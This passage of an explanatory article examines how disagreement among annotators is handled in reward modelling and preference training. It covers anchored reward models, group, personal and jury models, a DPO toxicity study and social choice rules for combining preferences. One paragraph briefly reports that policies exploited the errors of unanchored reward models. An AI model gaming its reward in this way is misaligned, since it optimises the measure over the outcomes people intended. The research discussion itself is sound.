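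The team trained reward models based on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on several datasets with more than one label per pair, including PersonalLLM, whose labels come from models instead of human annotators. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench and on PPE-P, a test of human preferences. The anchors in the last row came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a language model.

| Reward model | MultiPref: RewardBench | MultiPref: PPE-P | HelpSteer3: RewardBench | HelpSteer3: PPE-P | PersonalLLM: PPE-P |
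|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, majority labels | 75.9% | 57.1% | 77.7% | 60.3% | 59.5% |
| Single score, soft labels | 71.7% | 59.3% | 79.4% | 60.9% | 59.2% |
| Mean and spread | 73.2% | 57.7% | 78.7% | 60.3% | 59.5% |
| Mean and spread, with anchors | 80.4% | 58.2% | 83.8% | 61.4% | 60.8% |

Predicting a spread did not consistently help without anchors. Anchors added at least 4 points on RewardBench. But on human preferences, they added at most 1.3 points over the next best model, and soft labels did better on MultiPref.

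The gains may have little to do with disagreement. Fang and colleagues took their anchors from an existing reward model or from language models, and only the new method received them, so it had information about quality that the others lacked. Each anchor also came from a single model's score, so the spread that the reward model learned may reflect how hard that score is to predict rather than how much people disagree. Collecting the two labels from a varied group of annotators would test the idea properly.

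The anchored models also did better when the team used them to train policies. Policies soon exploited the errors of reward models trained on majority labels, or on means and spreads without anchors, while policies trained with the anchored models stayed stable. A larger reward model that gives a single score graded the results, so the experiment shows improvement by that one standard but doesn't show whether the policies better served users who disagree with each other.

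### Scores for groups, individuals and juries

Developers can make the hidden context explicit by recording who gave each label. They can then train a separate reward model for each group, or one model that receives the annotator's group along with the response. In the lock example, one group's score would rank the explanation first, and the other group's score would rank the advice first. Developers can then choose a rule for combining the scores. Averaging the benefits favours the explanation, while maximising the benefit to the worse-off group favours the advice, which gives both groups a benefit of 5.

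A personal reward model does the same for each user, based on that person's earlier choices. This suits matters of taste, such as the length of an answer, but it suits safety less well, because a person who wants help hurting someone could have a reward model that gives that help a high score.

In jury learning, a method from Mitchell Gordon and colleagues, a model learns to predict how each annotator would label a new item. The developer then decides who should sit on the jury, and the system combines those people's predicted labels. With seven of twelve jurors from the larger group, the lock jury would prefer the explanation to the advice by seven to five, and with seven from the smaller group, the result would reverse. Anyone can see and question the make-up of the jury. However, the jurors never see the response, so the verdict depends on how accurately the model predicts their labels.

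### How the handling of disagreement changed trained models

Most of these experiments measure reward models, but *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured what trained language models wrote. For the study, 1,095 people in the US and Germany rated responses to gender-related prompts for toxicity and four other qualities on five-point scales. About three people rated each of the 1,761 responses, and their ratings differed 85% of the time.

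The team then trained seven language models with DPO on five versions of the toxicity ratings, and GPT-4o-mini scored the results. Training on every rating cut the toxicity score by 0.242, and training on each response's average rating cut it by 0.229. The reduction was 0.158 with majority votes, 0.146 with a single rater's score, and 0.039 with only the responses on which all raters agreed.

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a meaningful signal and that majority voting suppresses it. A simpler explanation could be that using all the raters' information reduces random error, which it does whether or not the raters hold different values. Averaging the ratings and keeping every rating both use all that information, and averaging did almost as well even though it doesn't preserve disagreement. Requiring full agreement left only about 15% of the responses, so its weak result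 may reflect a lack of data.

The choice of annotators mattered too, but less. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on the same number of men's ratings. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants' ratings. These results don't show that one group gives better feedback. Conservative and Black participants had rated the original responses as more emotionally aware, and GPT-4o-mini's scores for emotional awareness may be closer to how the other groups judge it.

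### What it costs to keep track of disagreement

If a team assigns annotators at random, it can train a reward model on everyone's opinions with one label per comparison. It needs several labels per comparison to test whether the model identifies contested items, and to model groups or individuals it also needs a record of who gave each label.

Ali and colleagues asked participants for their gender, age, ethnicity and politics, and let them decline to answer. About 3% withheld their ethnicity, and a group model can't use those people's labels. Recording more traits also makes participants easier to identify. Only six were American Indian or Alaska Native, so adding an age band and a political party could identify one of them.

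Small groups also provide too little data. Those six people gave only 30 ratings, five each. Even the 138 Black participants gave only about 690, and the team had to merge "conservative" with "rather conservative" to get enough data. Merging gives each group more ratings but hides differences within it. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was only 0.33 to 0.44 within the groups the team compared, so a single score for each group would again average over people who disagree.

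### Choosing a rule for combining feedback

Since every reward model combines people's preferences by some rule, Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers should choose that rule deliberately, using social choice theory. This field studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, and has worked out which rules respect majorities, protect minorities or resist strategic voting. Developers who don't choose a rule get something close to the Borda count.

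Changing the rule doesn't always require new data. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that some rules need only a model that predicts what share of people prefer one response to another. One such rule counts how many alternatives each response beats by majority, and it would choose the explanation in the lock example. Other rules, such as counting first choices, need each person's full ranking.

No rule for combining preferences removes the underlying conflict. Suppose three equal groups rank the responses differently, from best to worst: explanation, advice, refusal; advice, refusal, explanation; and refusal, explanation, advice. Two thirds of people then prefer the explanation to the advice, two thirds the advice to the refusal, and two thirds the refusal to the explanation. Whichever response the model gives, most people would prefer another one. A Bradley–Terry model would give all three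 responses the same score, just as it would if everyone were indifferent between them.

Collecting preferences for a language model also differs from holding an election. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig's objection that voters choose from a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can write endless responses and changes as developers collect more feedback. No annotator can rank more than a tiny fraction of these responses, so any voting rule has to rely mostly on predicted votes. Developers also have to decide who counts as a voter.

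Sometimes the policy can avoid choosing a side. Chua and colleagues give the example of Malaysia's independence, which some people date to 1957, when Malaya became independent, and others to 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. A response can explain both dates, but the policy has to choose a side when people disagree about whether a response should reveal how to open a lock.

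In such cases, a developer could avoid any response that some people strongly reject, which would again favour the advice about better locks. But if students' opinions of the Pell Grant information varied enough, the same rule could keep it from the few who need it.

Automated tests can also penalise a developer for following a consistent policy. Zhang and colleagues used their five-level model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a test in which a language model grades the answers. In 21 of them, some chatbots complied and others refused, and the grader always preferred the answer that complied. In six others, a chatbot asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and the grader preferred another chatbot's answer in five of the six.
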